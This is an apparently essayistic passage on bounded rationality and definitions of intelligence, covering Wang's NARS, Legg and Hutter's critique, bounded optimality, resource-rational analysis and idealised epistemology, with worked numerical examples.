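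Wang thinks this approach is often proper in science, but that here the separate problems are aspects of a single one. Suppose a system must answer before it can consult everything it knows. Its answer will then depend on which beliefs it happens to consult, and so on what it was doing just before. Because it never compares all its beliefs, some conflicts will go undetected at first, and it will have to revise the beliefs involved when the conflicts emerge. When its memory fills up, it must discard something, but it does not have time to calculate how useful each belief would have been. A forgetting mechanism designed for a system with ample time could rely on that calculation, and would then be useless in this one. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), Wang concludes more generally that minor revisions of the traditional models will not produce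 the models he wants. He also denies that a limited system must come to resemble an unlimited one as it gets more resources.

The example shows that the shortages interact, which is the difficulty Knuuttila and Morgan raised about putting omitted factors back into a model. It does not show that studying them separately must fail. In a brake, friction heats the pads and heat changes the friction, yet engineers learned about friction and heat separately before combining the two. Wang needs the stronger claim that what researchers learn about one shortage alone is mostly wrong once the others are present. His main support for this is a system he designed with all the shortages present from the start.

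### A reasoning system built for shortage

Wang calls the system NARS, for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Users give it statements (such as "dove is a kind of bird") and questions in a formal language, and it draws conclusions by applying rules of inference. Unlike a mathematician working from axioms, it treats no statement about the world as certain.

Each belief in NARS carries two numbers. Let w be the amount of evidence that bears on the belief and w+ the part of it that is favourable. Then

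frequency = w+ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

where k is a positive constant, usually 1. Frequency is the share of the evidence in favour, and confidence measures how much evidence there is. Confidence rises as evidence comes in but never reaches 1, since more evidence could always follow.

Suppose NARS has two beliefs about whether swans are white and has never compared them. The newer belief rests on four European swans, all of them white, which gives it a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. The older one rests on five Australian swans, only one of which was white, so its frequency is 0.2 and its confidence is 5/6, or about 0.83.

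Now a user asks whether swans are white. Wang's *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* explains that NARS gives each belief a priority and draws beliefs at random, with chances proportional to their priorities. If the European belief has been useful lately and has a priority of 0.9, while the Australian one has fallen to 0.1, NARS will draw the European belief first nine times out of ten. When it does, it answers at once that all the evidence is in favour, with a confidence of 0.8.

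If NARS keeps working on the question, it may later draw the Australian belief as well. It then revises by pooling the evidence, which gives five white swans out of nine, a frequency of about 0.56 and a confidence of 0.9. The new confidence is higher than either of the old ones, although the two sets of evidence disagreed, because the new belief rests on more swans. NARS compares the new answer with the old, finds it better supported and reports it to the user. (Pooling is right only if the two beliefs rest on different swans. Otherwise the system would count some of them twice.)

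Five white swans out of nine and 5,000 out of 9,000 give the same frequency, about 0.56. But one more black swan would lower the first to 0.5 and leave the second almost unchanged. A single probability would hide this difference, which matters to a system that expects more evidence. NARS gives the first a confidence of 0.9 and the second 0.9999.

The system's other tasks affect whether it ever gets as far as the Australian swans. Every task has a priority u, which sets its share of processing time, and a durability d, a number between 0 and 1. After each period, the priority falls from u to u × d. Suppose the swan question is urgent but of passing interest, with a priority of 0.8 and a durability of 0.5, while a slower inquiry into bird migration has a priority of 0.4 and a durability of 0.9.

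| Periods elapsed | Priority of the swan question | Priority of the migration inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The swan question starts with twice as much time as the migration inquiry but has the smaller share after two periods. Wang calculates a task's total claim on the system's time by adding up its priority over its whole life, which gives u / (−ln d). This is 1.15 for the swan question and 3.80 for the migration inquiry, so the less urgent task has more than three times the total claim. In practice, NARS also adjusts u and d after every step. For instance, a question that has just received a good answer loses priority, and the belief that supplied the answer gains some.

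The stores, which Wang calls bags, have a fixed capacity. If the task bag holds only three items and a fourth arrives, NARS removes the one with the lowest priority. After two periods that could well be the swan question, even if the user has not had an answer. A smaller question that NARS derived from it, perhaps about Australian birds, may stay in the bag after the swan question is gone. Wang sees nothing wrong with this, because the system may need the result when a similar question comes up.

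NARS can therefore forget a belief in two ways, by rarely selecting it or by deleting it. It answers the same question differently at different times, depending on what it has been doing. It is not logically omniscient, because it cannot recall all its beliefs at once, let alone derive everything that follows from them. These features all result from allocating scarce time and space, rather than from being built in separately, and this is Wang's best evidence that they belong to one problem.

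NARS shows that one mechanism can produce all these features in a machine, but in people, forgetting and changing one's mind might still have different causes. Wang has also idealised, because users of NARS must write in a formal language and its rules of inference stay fixed while its beliefs change. He promises only that the answers will improve somewhat with time, and he advises anyone who already has an efficient method for a problem to use it instead of NARS.

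### "Superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter knew Wang's 1995 definition and rejected it. They list it with three others that mention limits, by David Poole, Ray Kurzweil, and Newell and Simon, and consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, as they seem to be, every agent already has them and a definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, a definition that mentions them gives the wrong result, because someone might discover a vastly more powerful model of computation, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

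Legg and Hutter add that people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people would not consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence out of each unit of computation a key goal of the field, but they regard efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence.

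Wang requires insufficiency, which is stricter than being limited, so the charge that limits are superfluous fails against him. Every physical machine is limited, but the calculator has enough for its purposes, so Wang's condition excludes it. The condition also excludes many theoretical models, and Wang says that he states the requirement of finiteness mainly with them in mind. He suggests that psychologists seldom mention the condition in their definitions because they compare people with one another, and all people work under the same kind of shortage. A definition that also covers machines has to state the condition explicitly.

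The rat example is not a problem for Wang either, because he treats a shortage of resources as a condition under which intelligence operates and does not divide ability by brain size. In his view, one system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently. A rat that could learn as well as a human would therefore be roughly as intelligent as a human, as Legg and Hutter think it should be.

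The vastly more powerful computer is a better objection, but its strength depends on how powerful the computer is. The chess machine that needed 32 million years to look sixteen moves ahead would finish in about 17 minutes if it were a trillion times faster. But if the number of continuations kept growing at the same rate, looking eight moves further would take the faster machine 32 million years again. If people kept sending it new problems of every kind, it would still constantly run short of time, and Wang could call it highly intelligent.

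Wang's definition excludes only a machine with enough resources for everything anyone could ever ask of it. Legg and Hutter find that result absurd, but Wang accepts it, appealing to how people use the word "intelligence". All the intelligence tests he knows of have a time limit, explicit or implicit. People also don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best one, which he says is basically what AIXI does.

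Ordinary usage only partly supports him. English speakers do call a stupid person slow. But an examiner may set a time limit for practical reasons, such as someone else needing the room, and people don't consider Darwin less intelligent for taking twenty years to publish his theory.

### The machine with every answer in a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, all written down in advance by its programmers. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to say whether the partner is a person. Block thought it obvious that such a machine has no intelligence, and concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces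 its behaviour.

Legg and Hutter would accept such a table as intelligent, but by Wang's definition it is not, which is the conclusion Block wanted. The table never gains or loses an entry, so its ability is fixed. Because the programmers had to foresee every dog the judge might name, the table can mention the judge's dog by name an hour after being told about it, which may look like learning but isn't. The machine was also never short of knowledge or time.

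That verdict rests mostly on the word "adaptation", however, and it is less clear that the shortage contributes anything. A much weaker condition would also exclude the table. Legg and Hutter mention a proposal by the computer scientist David Dowe that a machine should pass the Turing test only if it holds its knowledge in compressed form. AIXI would meet this condition, because its whole definition fits in one equation. Someone can therefore agree with Block about the table and still think AIXI is intelligent. To exclude AIXI, Wang has to rely on the separate intuition that exhaustive search is unintelligent.

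The table would also be too large for any physical machine to hold. If a judge made twenty remarks and each could be any one of only a thousand sentences, the table would need 10^60 entries just for the last reply. Legg and Hutter can say that physical limits already rule out the table, so a definition of intelligence doesn't have to. Wang can answer that, because of those limits, anything that really holds a conversation must generalise from the few cases it has met, and that this is the ability people find missing in the table.

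Wang makes a good case that shortage causes intelligence, but this doesn't establish his view that shortage is part of what intelligence is. Hunger may explain why cats hunt, but a well-fed cat stalking a sparrow is still hunting, so hunger is not part of what hunting is.

### Scarce experience and free computation

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill at a range of tasks, given the knowledge its designers built in, the experience it has had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. The definition takes account of limits on experience but not on computation. If two programs start with no knowledge of a card game and reach the same standard, one after fifty games and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

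He distrusts skill as evidence of intelligence because designers can produce it with prepared knowledge or extra training. Wang makes a similar point about IQ tests. People start with much the same abilities, so someone who does well on a test has probably learned well. But programmers can build a machine that does well on the same test and can learn nothing else.

Block's table does as badly by Chollet's standard as by Wang's, because it consists entirely of prepared knowledge and acquires no new skill. Chollet gets this result without mentioning time or memory. He noted that one could also account for how efficiently a system uses computation, but left this out of his formula. An agent that learned a great deal from each observation by thinking about it for a million years would therefore score well, as it would on Υ. Chollet's definition thus supports Wang's requirement that knowledge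 be limited, but not his requirement that resources be limited.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures this kind of efficiency. A machine is given unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also new to the game. Under the rule published at launch, the foundation divides the human number by the machine's and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions for a level, a machine that took 20 would score 25 per cent on it, and one that took 100 would score 1 per cent.

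Squaring heavily penalises blind trial and error. But only moves in the game count as actions, and the game waits while the machine deliberates, so long deliberation does not lower the score. To test intelligence as Wang defines it, the foundation would need games that continue while the player deliberates and that sometimes interrupt one another. It would also have to not interfere with the machine's memory between games, so that the machine itself had to choose what to keep.

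### Who decides what is defining

Wang's argument works only if shortage is a defining feature of intelligence, and he put it into the definition himself. Legg and Hutter could use the same form of argument equally well against him, so it cannot show which side is right. If success in many environments is the defining feature, then Wang's theory is about something other than intelligence, because he judges adaptation by the attempt and not by the result, and so leaves success out.

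Wang answers that some definitions are better than others. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, while a researcher who proposes a use in a working definition has to justify it. He borrows four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up to define probability. A good working definition stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is simple. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition, but questions how well it meets the other two requirements. He thinks people do not call a program intelligent for sorting a list or doing arithmetic, whereas Υ would give almost any program at least a small score. As for fruitfulness, he used his own definition to work out how to design NARS. He admits that researchers weigh the four requirements differently and that there is no objective way to set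 the weights.

Legg and Hutter also made a choice of this kind. Some of the experts they quote mentioned limits, but Legg and Hutter left limits out because of the argument about the rat and the powerful computer.

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's paper and, in 2020, commentaries on it from other researchers. OpenNARS's *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* reports that 110 experts received invitations during the review process, and that Wang's definition won more agreement than any other in a related survey of 567 people. Some of those who responded disagreed about the resource constraint. OpenNARS is an open-source project that develops Wang's system, so it has an interest in the result. Popularity among specialists is relevant to whether a definition is close to common usage, but it is little evidence that the definition meets the other three requirements.

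Crosby and Shevlin (2020) thought that Wang had captured many key components of intelligence but that success at tasks should count for slightly more. This seems right, because under Wang's definition a system could adjust sensibly to everything that happened to it, fail at everything it tried and still count as intelligent. Wang would reply that no system can guarantee success when the future may differ from the past. Legg and Hutter agree about single cases, such as the player shot over the thirteenth note, but their measure also averages over many environments, and Wang offers no equivalent.

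Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepted Wang's definition as one among several but not as the only one, and thought it was not exact enough. Wang had already conceded the first point in his paper by writing that no working definition is the correct one. The complaint about exactness is harder to answer. It is easy to say whether a calculator runs short of knowledge or resources, but much harder to say how often a system must run short, and on what range of tasks, before shortage counts as its normal condition. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, kept the condition that knowledge and resources are insufficient and qualified the adaptation as "discretionarily constrained".

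Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had set out to define artificial intelligence but had offered only a theory of what intelligence is. If so, Wang's position is in some ways stronger. Because a theory can be wrong, evidence can support it, and we can learn more about minds from it than from a stipulated definition, which cannot be false. The theory would be that forgetting, changes of mind and dependence on context all come from a shortage of knowledge and resources. If psychologists found that this was true of people, shortage would be central to human intelligence however the word "intelligence" was defined, and a model without shortage would leave out the cause of much that it was meant to explain.

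Wang says that Legg and Hutter's definition is not wrong, and that NARS and AIXI address fundamentally different problems. He therefore can't accuse Legg and Hutter of a mistake about intelligence. He can still object when someone takes a result about AIXI as advice for a system that is short of time, because the difference between the problems is a reason to doubt that the result carries over.

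## The case for finding the best program a limited machine can run

Wang rejected optimal results as the standard for designing a mind. Other theorists keep the idea of a best solution but make the machine's limits part of the problem, so the best agent is the one that performs best on the hardware it has. The same idea appeared in the defence of Yudkowsky's inference, where an imagined infinite computer searched for the chess program that wins most often on a given laptop. These theorists generalise the idea into a definition of rational behaviour that a real machine can satisfy.

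### The cost of thinking about thinking

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician I. J. Good was among the first to point out, in 1952, that following the rules of rational choice takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in limiting. In 1971 he distinguished Type I rationality, which means maximising expected utility as if deliberation took no time or effort, from Type II rationality, which means maximising it after allowing for both.

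Another statistician, Leonard Savage, described a case where the two lead to different choices. Suppose someone offers $10 to anyone who can name the billionth digit of π. The standard theory assumes logical omniscience, so a bettor ought to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. A type II agent compares calculating with guessing. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1, while calculating is worth $10 minus its cost. The agent therefore calculates if the cost is below $9 and guesses if it is higher.

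But the agent may not know how much effort calculating the digit will take. It could find out by looking up methods and timing them on easier digits, but that also takes effort and may not be worthwhile. Deciding whether it is worthwhile takes more thought, and so on without end. Savage suspected that any theory that took the effort of thinking into account would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

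Allowing only one level of thinking about thinking does not solve the problem. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, examines what type II rationality would require of a chess program with a fixed time for each move. The program must carry out whichever sequence of analysis ends in the best move, out of all those that fit into the time. To pick that sequence, it would have to work out where each one leads, which is often harder than choosing a move. So type II rationality, taken literally, still requires an unlimited player, but one that chooses between analyses instead of moves. Good proposed a simple and nearly practical way for a chess program to control its own search, but it was far from optimal, and his definition gives no reason to settle for it.

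### Judging programs instead of deliberations

Russell and Subramanian stop the regress by judging the agent's program over all the situations it may meet, rather than judging each deliberation. They compare this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of how a philosophy department admits doctoral students. The department cannot work out the ideal amount of thought to give every applicant, but it can adopt a procedure, see how well it works, and change it if another would work better. The best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

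The formal definition has four ingredients. M is a machine, and L is the set of programs it can run. E is a set of environments, each with a probability. U is a utility function, which gives a value to every complete history of an environment. V(l, M, E, U) is the utility to expect when program l runs on machine M in an environment drawn from E. The bounded-optimal program is then

l* = argmax(l in L) V(l, M, E, U)

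The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not represent it. The environment continues to run while the program computes. If the program has not reached a decision by the next moment, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action.

The regress ends because the time a program spends thinking about its own thinking counts like any other time it uses. Spending a second on deciding how long to deliberate delays the program's actions but may improve its decision, and V reflects both effects. If a program that never considers the question has a higher V, it is the better program, so no level of deliberation needs to be justified by a further level.

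This standard differs from what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, which an agent meets if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches the whole game tree meets the standard of calculative rationality, but it may take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. No program on a real machine can produce the right moves by the time they are due.

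A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold 2^67,000,000 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them do not play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules, even though nobody knows which.

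Moving from actions to programs can also change what theorists conclude about rational behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players with no computational limits know how many rounds they will play, they defect in every round. Nothing can deter defection in the last round, so nothing can deter it in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, the game has an essentially cooperative equilibrium. The prediction of constant defection fails the survival test because it no longer holds when the players' memory is finite.

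### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their definition with a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. It must sort each letter before the next arrives. Suppose a correctly sorted letter scores 1 and any other result scores 0. The machine can use three reading procedures, with accuracies and running times taken from one of their examples. The table gives the expected score of each procedure on its own, first with a known deadline and then with a deadline equally likely to fall at any moment in an interval.

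| Procedure | Accuracy | Running time | Deadline at 6 s | Deadline at 8 s | Random, 0–10 s | Random, 0–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 s | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The slow procedure is the most accurate, but it is useless if the deadline falls at six seconds. It also does worse than the medium procedure when the deadline falls at random within ten seconds. The slow procedure then finishes in time for only 30 per cent of letters and reads 70 per cent of those correctly, or 21 per cent of all letters. The medium procedure finishes in time for half the letters and reads half of those correctly, or 25 per cent of all letters. An unlimited agent would always prefer the slow procedure, because it would get the result at once.

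The machine could also run several procedures in turn and act on the best result it has when the next letter is about to arrive. This has no advantage when the deadline is known, and Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is then the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. When the deadline is random, it can be useful to get a quick answer first and a better one later. In the example, running the quick procedure before the medium one happens to make no difference overall. The machine gains when the deadline falls between two and five seconds, but loses exactly as much when it falls between five and seven, because the medium procedure finishes later.

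Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter using forty imaginary neural networks, whose accuracy rose steeply with running time at first and then levelled off. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored about 7 per cent more than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the letters' arrival times became more variable.

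Wang requires an intelligent system to be able to give an early answer and improve it later. Russell and Subramanian derive much the same behaviour as the best use of a limited machine, and they also show when that behaviour is worthwhile. If the sorter knows it has eight seconds, it should spend seven of them on the slow procedure, even though it will have no answer ready after two.

### When a faster machine is allowed

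Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to small changes in hardware. With a six-second deadline, the medium procedure is best, but on a machine one sixth faster, the slow procedure finishes just in time and becomes best. A proof that one program is optimal may therefore no longer hold on a different processor.

Russell and Subramanian define a weaker property to get round this. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a machine k times as fast as M. The program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

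V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

In sufficiently complex environments, the program l on the faster machine does at least as well in the worst case as any program on the original machine. The theory of algorithms similarly ignores constant factors. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine rather than give the program more time, because these programs control their own running time.

Under the weaker definition, a single program can handle every pattern of deadlines. The designer finds the best program for a known deadline of one second, then for two, four, eight and so on, and has the machine run them one after another. With the three reading procedures, this universal program does nothing for the one-second deadline, runs the quick procedure for the two-second deadline and again for the four-second one, and then runs the slow procedure.

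A machine four times faster always makes up for the time this wastes. If a rival acts after t seconds, the first deadline in the series that is long enough is less than 2t, and the deadlines up to and including it total less than 4t. On such a machine, the universal program completes the slow procedure after 2.75 seconds. When the deadline is random and falls within ten seconds, it scores about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine.

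On the original machine, however, the slow procedure would not finish until the eleventh second, so the universal program scores only 0.16. With a known deadline at six seconds it scores 0.2, while the medium procedure would score 0.5. The concession therefore gives up the claim that the program makes the best use of the machine the agent actually has. A fourfold slowdown can make an agent miss its deadline, whereas it only delays the result of a sorting algorithm. The definition also sets no upper limit on k. Russell and Subramanian would be happy with a program of this kind "unless k were enormous", but a program that needs a machine a million times faster still satisfies the definition.

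In return, designers get results that outlast a particular processor and programs that they can combine into larger systems. They still have to supply some information. If a result loses value steadily with delay and there is no deadline signal, the universal program cannot determine when to stop, so the designer gives it a target quality. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level. It is like the acceptable price of Simon's house seller, except that the designer works it out beforehand.

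### Applying the idea to people

Cognitive scientists have adapted bounded optimality to human minds. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the mind that would achieve the highest expected utility over a lifetime, out of all the minds that a given brain could support. To study single decisions, they divide a life into episodes. Thinking in one episode uses up time and attention that the person could have spent on later ones, so they subtract a cost. If H is the set of rules of thumb, or heuristics, that the brain can carry out, the resource-rational heuristic is

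h* = argmax(h in H) [expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation]

The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes, which mental resources it occupies, and what those resources would be worth elsewhere.

Suppose a shopper can choose a kettle in two ways. Comparing prices takes one minute and leads on average to a choice worth $20 to her. Imagining how each kettle would perform in every situation takes thirty minutes and leads to a choice worth $26. If her time is worth 10 cents a minute, the second method is better, leaving her $23.00 after subtracting the value of her time, against $19.90 for the first. At 30 cents a minute, the first is better, at $19.70 against $17.00. Only the value of her time differs between the two cases.

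The formula has the same form as Good's type II rationality, but Lieder and Griffiths avoid restarting the regress by denying that the shopper has to solve it. They contrast their approach with the economist George Stigler's work on the cost of gathering information, in which the decision-maker faces the optimisation problem. In resource-rational analysis, the person usually already has a good heuristic from evolution, childhood development and learning, and uses it when the decision comes up.

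This also helps answer the objection that setting a sensible threshold for satisficing may take as much calculation as finding the best option. The economist Andrew Caplin and his colleagues showed that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is the best strategy for certain problems in which gathering information uses resources. A person can follow this strategy without knowing the proof if experience has set the threshold at roughly the right level.

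Lieder and Griffiths count several other proposals as variations on the same principle, including the philosopher Thomas Icard's "boundedly rational analysis" of 2014. They describe their own version as a method for generating hypotheses. The researcher specifies the problem that some part of the mind solves and guesses which mental operations are available and how much time and effort they take. The researcher then derives the best heuristic and compares its predictions with experiments on people. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and starts again.

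Models of limited choosers as optimisers under constraints have been popular in economics partly because they fit Milton Friedman's "as if" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method allows a model to ignore what actually causes a choice. People need only behave as if they had solved the optimisation problem. Simon, by contrast, wanted to know the process by which people choose. Lieder and Griffiths fall between the two, since they treat the optimisation as a research tool but hope that people actually use the heuristic it yields.

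Resource-rational analysis can be a useful method without showing that people are resource-rational. Rahnev's *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans* (2020) complained that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes slide from recommending the method to suggesting that people really are resource-rational. In their response to commentators, they wrote that they were not arguing that the human mind is rational in this sense. If a researcher keeps adjusting the assumptions about how many resources thinking uses until the best heuristic matches what people do, the match cannot show that people make the best use of their resources.

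### What the designer has to know

Bounded optimality models the agent's limited time and memory, but it still idealises other things. The mail-sorter calculation assumes that the designer knows how accurate each procedure is, how long it takes and when letters are likely to arrive. A mistake about any of these can lead her to choose the wrong program. If she expects deadlines within ten seconds but they are spread over twenty, she will install the medium procedure, which scores 0.375, when the slow one would have scored 0.455.

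Russell and Subramanian show that learning can remove part of this assumption. Suppose a learning method finds procedures within 0.02 of the best possible accuracy for their running times, and estimates the accuracy of each to within 0.01. Their theorem guarantees that the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.04. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the training letters may be unrepresentative. The result still assumes that the learning takes place outside the agent, that the letters keep coming from the same source, and that the running times and the pattern of deadlines are given.

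Another way to avoid assuming that the designer knows the true environment is to average over possible environments, as AIXI does. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) does this by combining bounded optimality with Legg's measure of intelligence, before turning to agents computed by their own environment. The agent has a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a fixed amount of memory, and the best program is the one with the highest weighted average performance across all computable environments. As with AIXI, someone still has to choose the weights, and that choice affects which program is best.

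When the machine is a person, its limits are the hardest thing to know. Several commentators told Lieder and Griffiths that researchers have no principled way of identifying them, and that existing studies assume very different ones. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that this is a critical bottleneck. When someone performs badly, the cause may be a poor strategy, a tight constraint or both. Lieder and Griffiths think that assuming optimality helps to separate the two, because it rules out poor strategies from the start. That is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but other evidence is needed to show whether people do use poor strategies. As a safeguard, Lieder and Griffiths say researchers should test the assumed limits or base them on existing measurements.

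The designer's search is idealised as well. The mail sorter's forty networks allow about a trillion possible selections, even when the designer orders each selection from the least accurate network to the most accurate. Russell and Subramanian's method avoids checking them one by one and needs only roughly a million steps. They offer no comparable method for finding the best chess program that fits into 8 megabytes.

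### An unlimited designer behind a limited agent

Someone who agrees with Wang can object that bounded optimality still assumes what he would count as sufficient knowledge and resources, but gives them to the designer instead of the agent. The agent is short of time, but the designer knows the machine, the utility function and the probability of every environment, and can search for as long as necessary. In Orseau and Ring's version, even an unlimited search would not be enough, because the definition of the best program is uncomputable. The program itself is still an ordinary one that runs within its limits.

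The reply is that the analyst does the search, not the agent. A program can be the best for its machine even if nobody has compared it with the rest, just as a chess position can be won for White even if nobody can find the winning strategy. The agent still has to act before it has finished thinking. The model therefore passes the target test when the target is how an agent copes with too little time, because the model doesn't describe the analyst's powers. Bounded optimality survives the objection as a definition or as a standard for judging agents.

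This approach is less secure as a guide to construction. Engineers are limited too, and a team looking for the best program must decide how long to keep looking, so the team now faces Good's problem instead of the agent. Orseau and Ring make a related point about their agents. Once such an agent is running, its choices follow from its initial program, so they locate genuine choice in the programmers who wrote it, who are themselves part of the world.

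If the position is meant to describe people, some real process must find the program that a designer would otherwise choose. Evolution and learning do not reason about how long to search, so they avoid the regress. But their search is limited and may end well short of the best heuristic. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and suggest that even a resource-rational mind may need heuristics for choosing its heuristics. Using them ends the regress, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

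A further difficulty with equating bounded optimality with intelligence is that the best program for a task may need little intelligence. If the only task is to name the billionth digit of π, the best program prints the digit immediately, without calculation, because the designer has already worked it out. In general, the more the designer knows about the tasks ahead, the less the best program may have to work out for itself, and with enough memory it could resemble Block's table of conversations. Russell and Subramanian partly allow for this when they suggest that artificial intelligence is the study of bounded optimality "particularly in the context of complex task environments". To rule out such programs, the range of tasks must be too wide for prepared answers to fit into the machine.

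A machine that meets such a range will probably have to learn while it works. Russell and Subramanian expect that, if its program is too small to settle into one lasting form, the machine will have to prepare for the near future and rewrite the program as it becomes obsolete. The agent then does part of the search for a better program on its own time, and the analyst can no longer take responsibility for that part.

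## The case for choosing idealisations by purpose

Wang, Hutter, and Russell and Subramanian disagree about which model of a mind to start from. The philosopher Daniel Greco doubts that any one model is the right place to start. In his view, every model of a mind contains falsehoods, and a falsehood is good or bad only for some purpose.

Greco works in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. The field's best-known idealised mind is the logically omniscient believer, who believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Critics usually object that nobody is like her, but whether that counts against the model depends on what it is used for.

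### How a model makes its believer omniscient

Theorists who describe omniscient people usually do so because of the mathematics they use to represent belief, not because they set out to. *A Model for Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, explains the standard method using the example of a man who knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but not whether it is sunny in London. Among the worlds he considers possible, some have sun in London and others have rain, but all have sun in San Francisco. He knows whatever is true in every world he considers possible. If a reliable source tells him that London is sunny, he discards the rainy worlds and so knows more.

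Let W be the set of worlds that a believer considers possible, and treat each statement as the set of worlds in which it is true. She believes p if W lies inside p. If q follows from p, then q is true in every world where p is true. So if she believes p, W also lies inside q, and she believes q however long the proof is. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible world, so she believes every theorem, whatever W contains.

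Probabilities have the same effect. Lagrange's four-square theorem states that every whole number is the sum of four squares, as 7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved it in 1770, but mathematicians had suspected it for well over a century. A reader in 1700 who had checked the first thousand numbers might have been 95 per cent confident that it was true. Suppose she also gave sun in London a probability of 0.6 and rain 0.4. The theorem is true in both the sunny world and the rainy one, so its probability is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. To be only 95 per cent confident, she would have to give the other 5 per cent to a world in which some number needs five squares. No such world exists, so under the model she must be certain of the theorem seventy years before anyone proved it.

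Some philosophers would say she has made a mistake. If she is 95 per cent confident, she should be glad to sell for 96 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true, and she would then lose 4 cents whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Many Bayesians, who represent belief by probabilities, argue from such losses that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

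Yet her caution was sensible. Pierre de Fermat had conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime, and the first five are. But in 1732 Leonhard Euler found that the sixth, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641. Under the model, the reader in 1700 must be certain both that this conjecture is false and that the four-square theorem is true, but she could not tell the two cases apart without doing the mathematics.

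### A standard that nobody can meet

One defence of the omniscient believer is that it shows how people ought to think. David Christensen is among the main philosophers who treat Bayesian reasoning as such an ideal. A person can learn from an ideal where she falls short of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives consistency as an example. A reflective adult checks more of her beliefs against one another than a young child does, and it seems fair to call the adult more rational.

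*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2021) defends ideal epistemology against three complaints. The first is that ideal epistemologists may have changed the subject, since many people are rational by ordinary standards but nobody is by the ideal one. The second is that people cannot be obliged to meet a standard they are unable to meet. The third is that a standard everyone fails seems pointless, because it does not separate a careful investigator from a conspiracy theorist.

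Her answer starts from Angelika Kratzer's linguistic theory of the word "ought". A person ought to do something if she does it in all the best possibilities that are open. To apply the word, a speaker therefore needs a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and a list of facts to hold fixed. In Carr's example, Kerry's library books are due at six o'clock, so she ought to return them by then. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The two statements don't conflict, because both use the library's ranking but the second also holds fixed that she will be late.

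Carr thinks "rational" works in the same way. People ought never to forget evidence, but someone who has forgotten some ought to have beliefs that fit what she remembers. Holding a limitation fixed removes the possibilities in which the agent overcomes it, so whatever she then ought to do is possible within that limitation. This satisfies the principle that "ought" implies "can" without changing how possibilities are ranked. Ideal epistemologists hold no cognitive limitations fixed, so by their standard the reader in 1700 ought to be certain of the theorem. If we hold fixed that she cannot find a proof, being 95 per cent confident may be perfectly rational.

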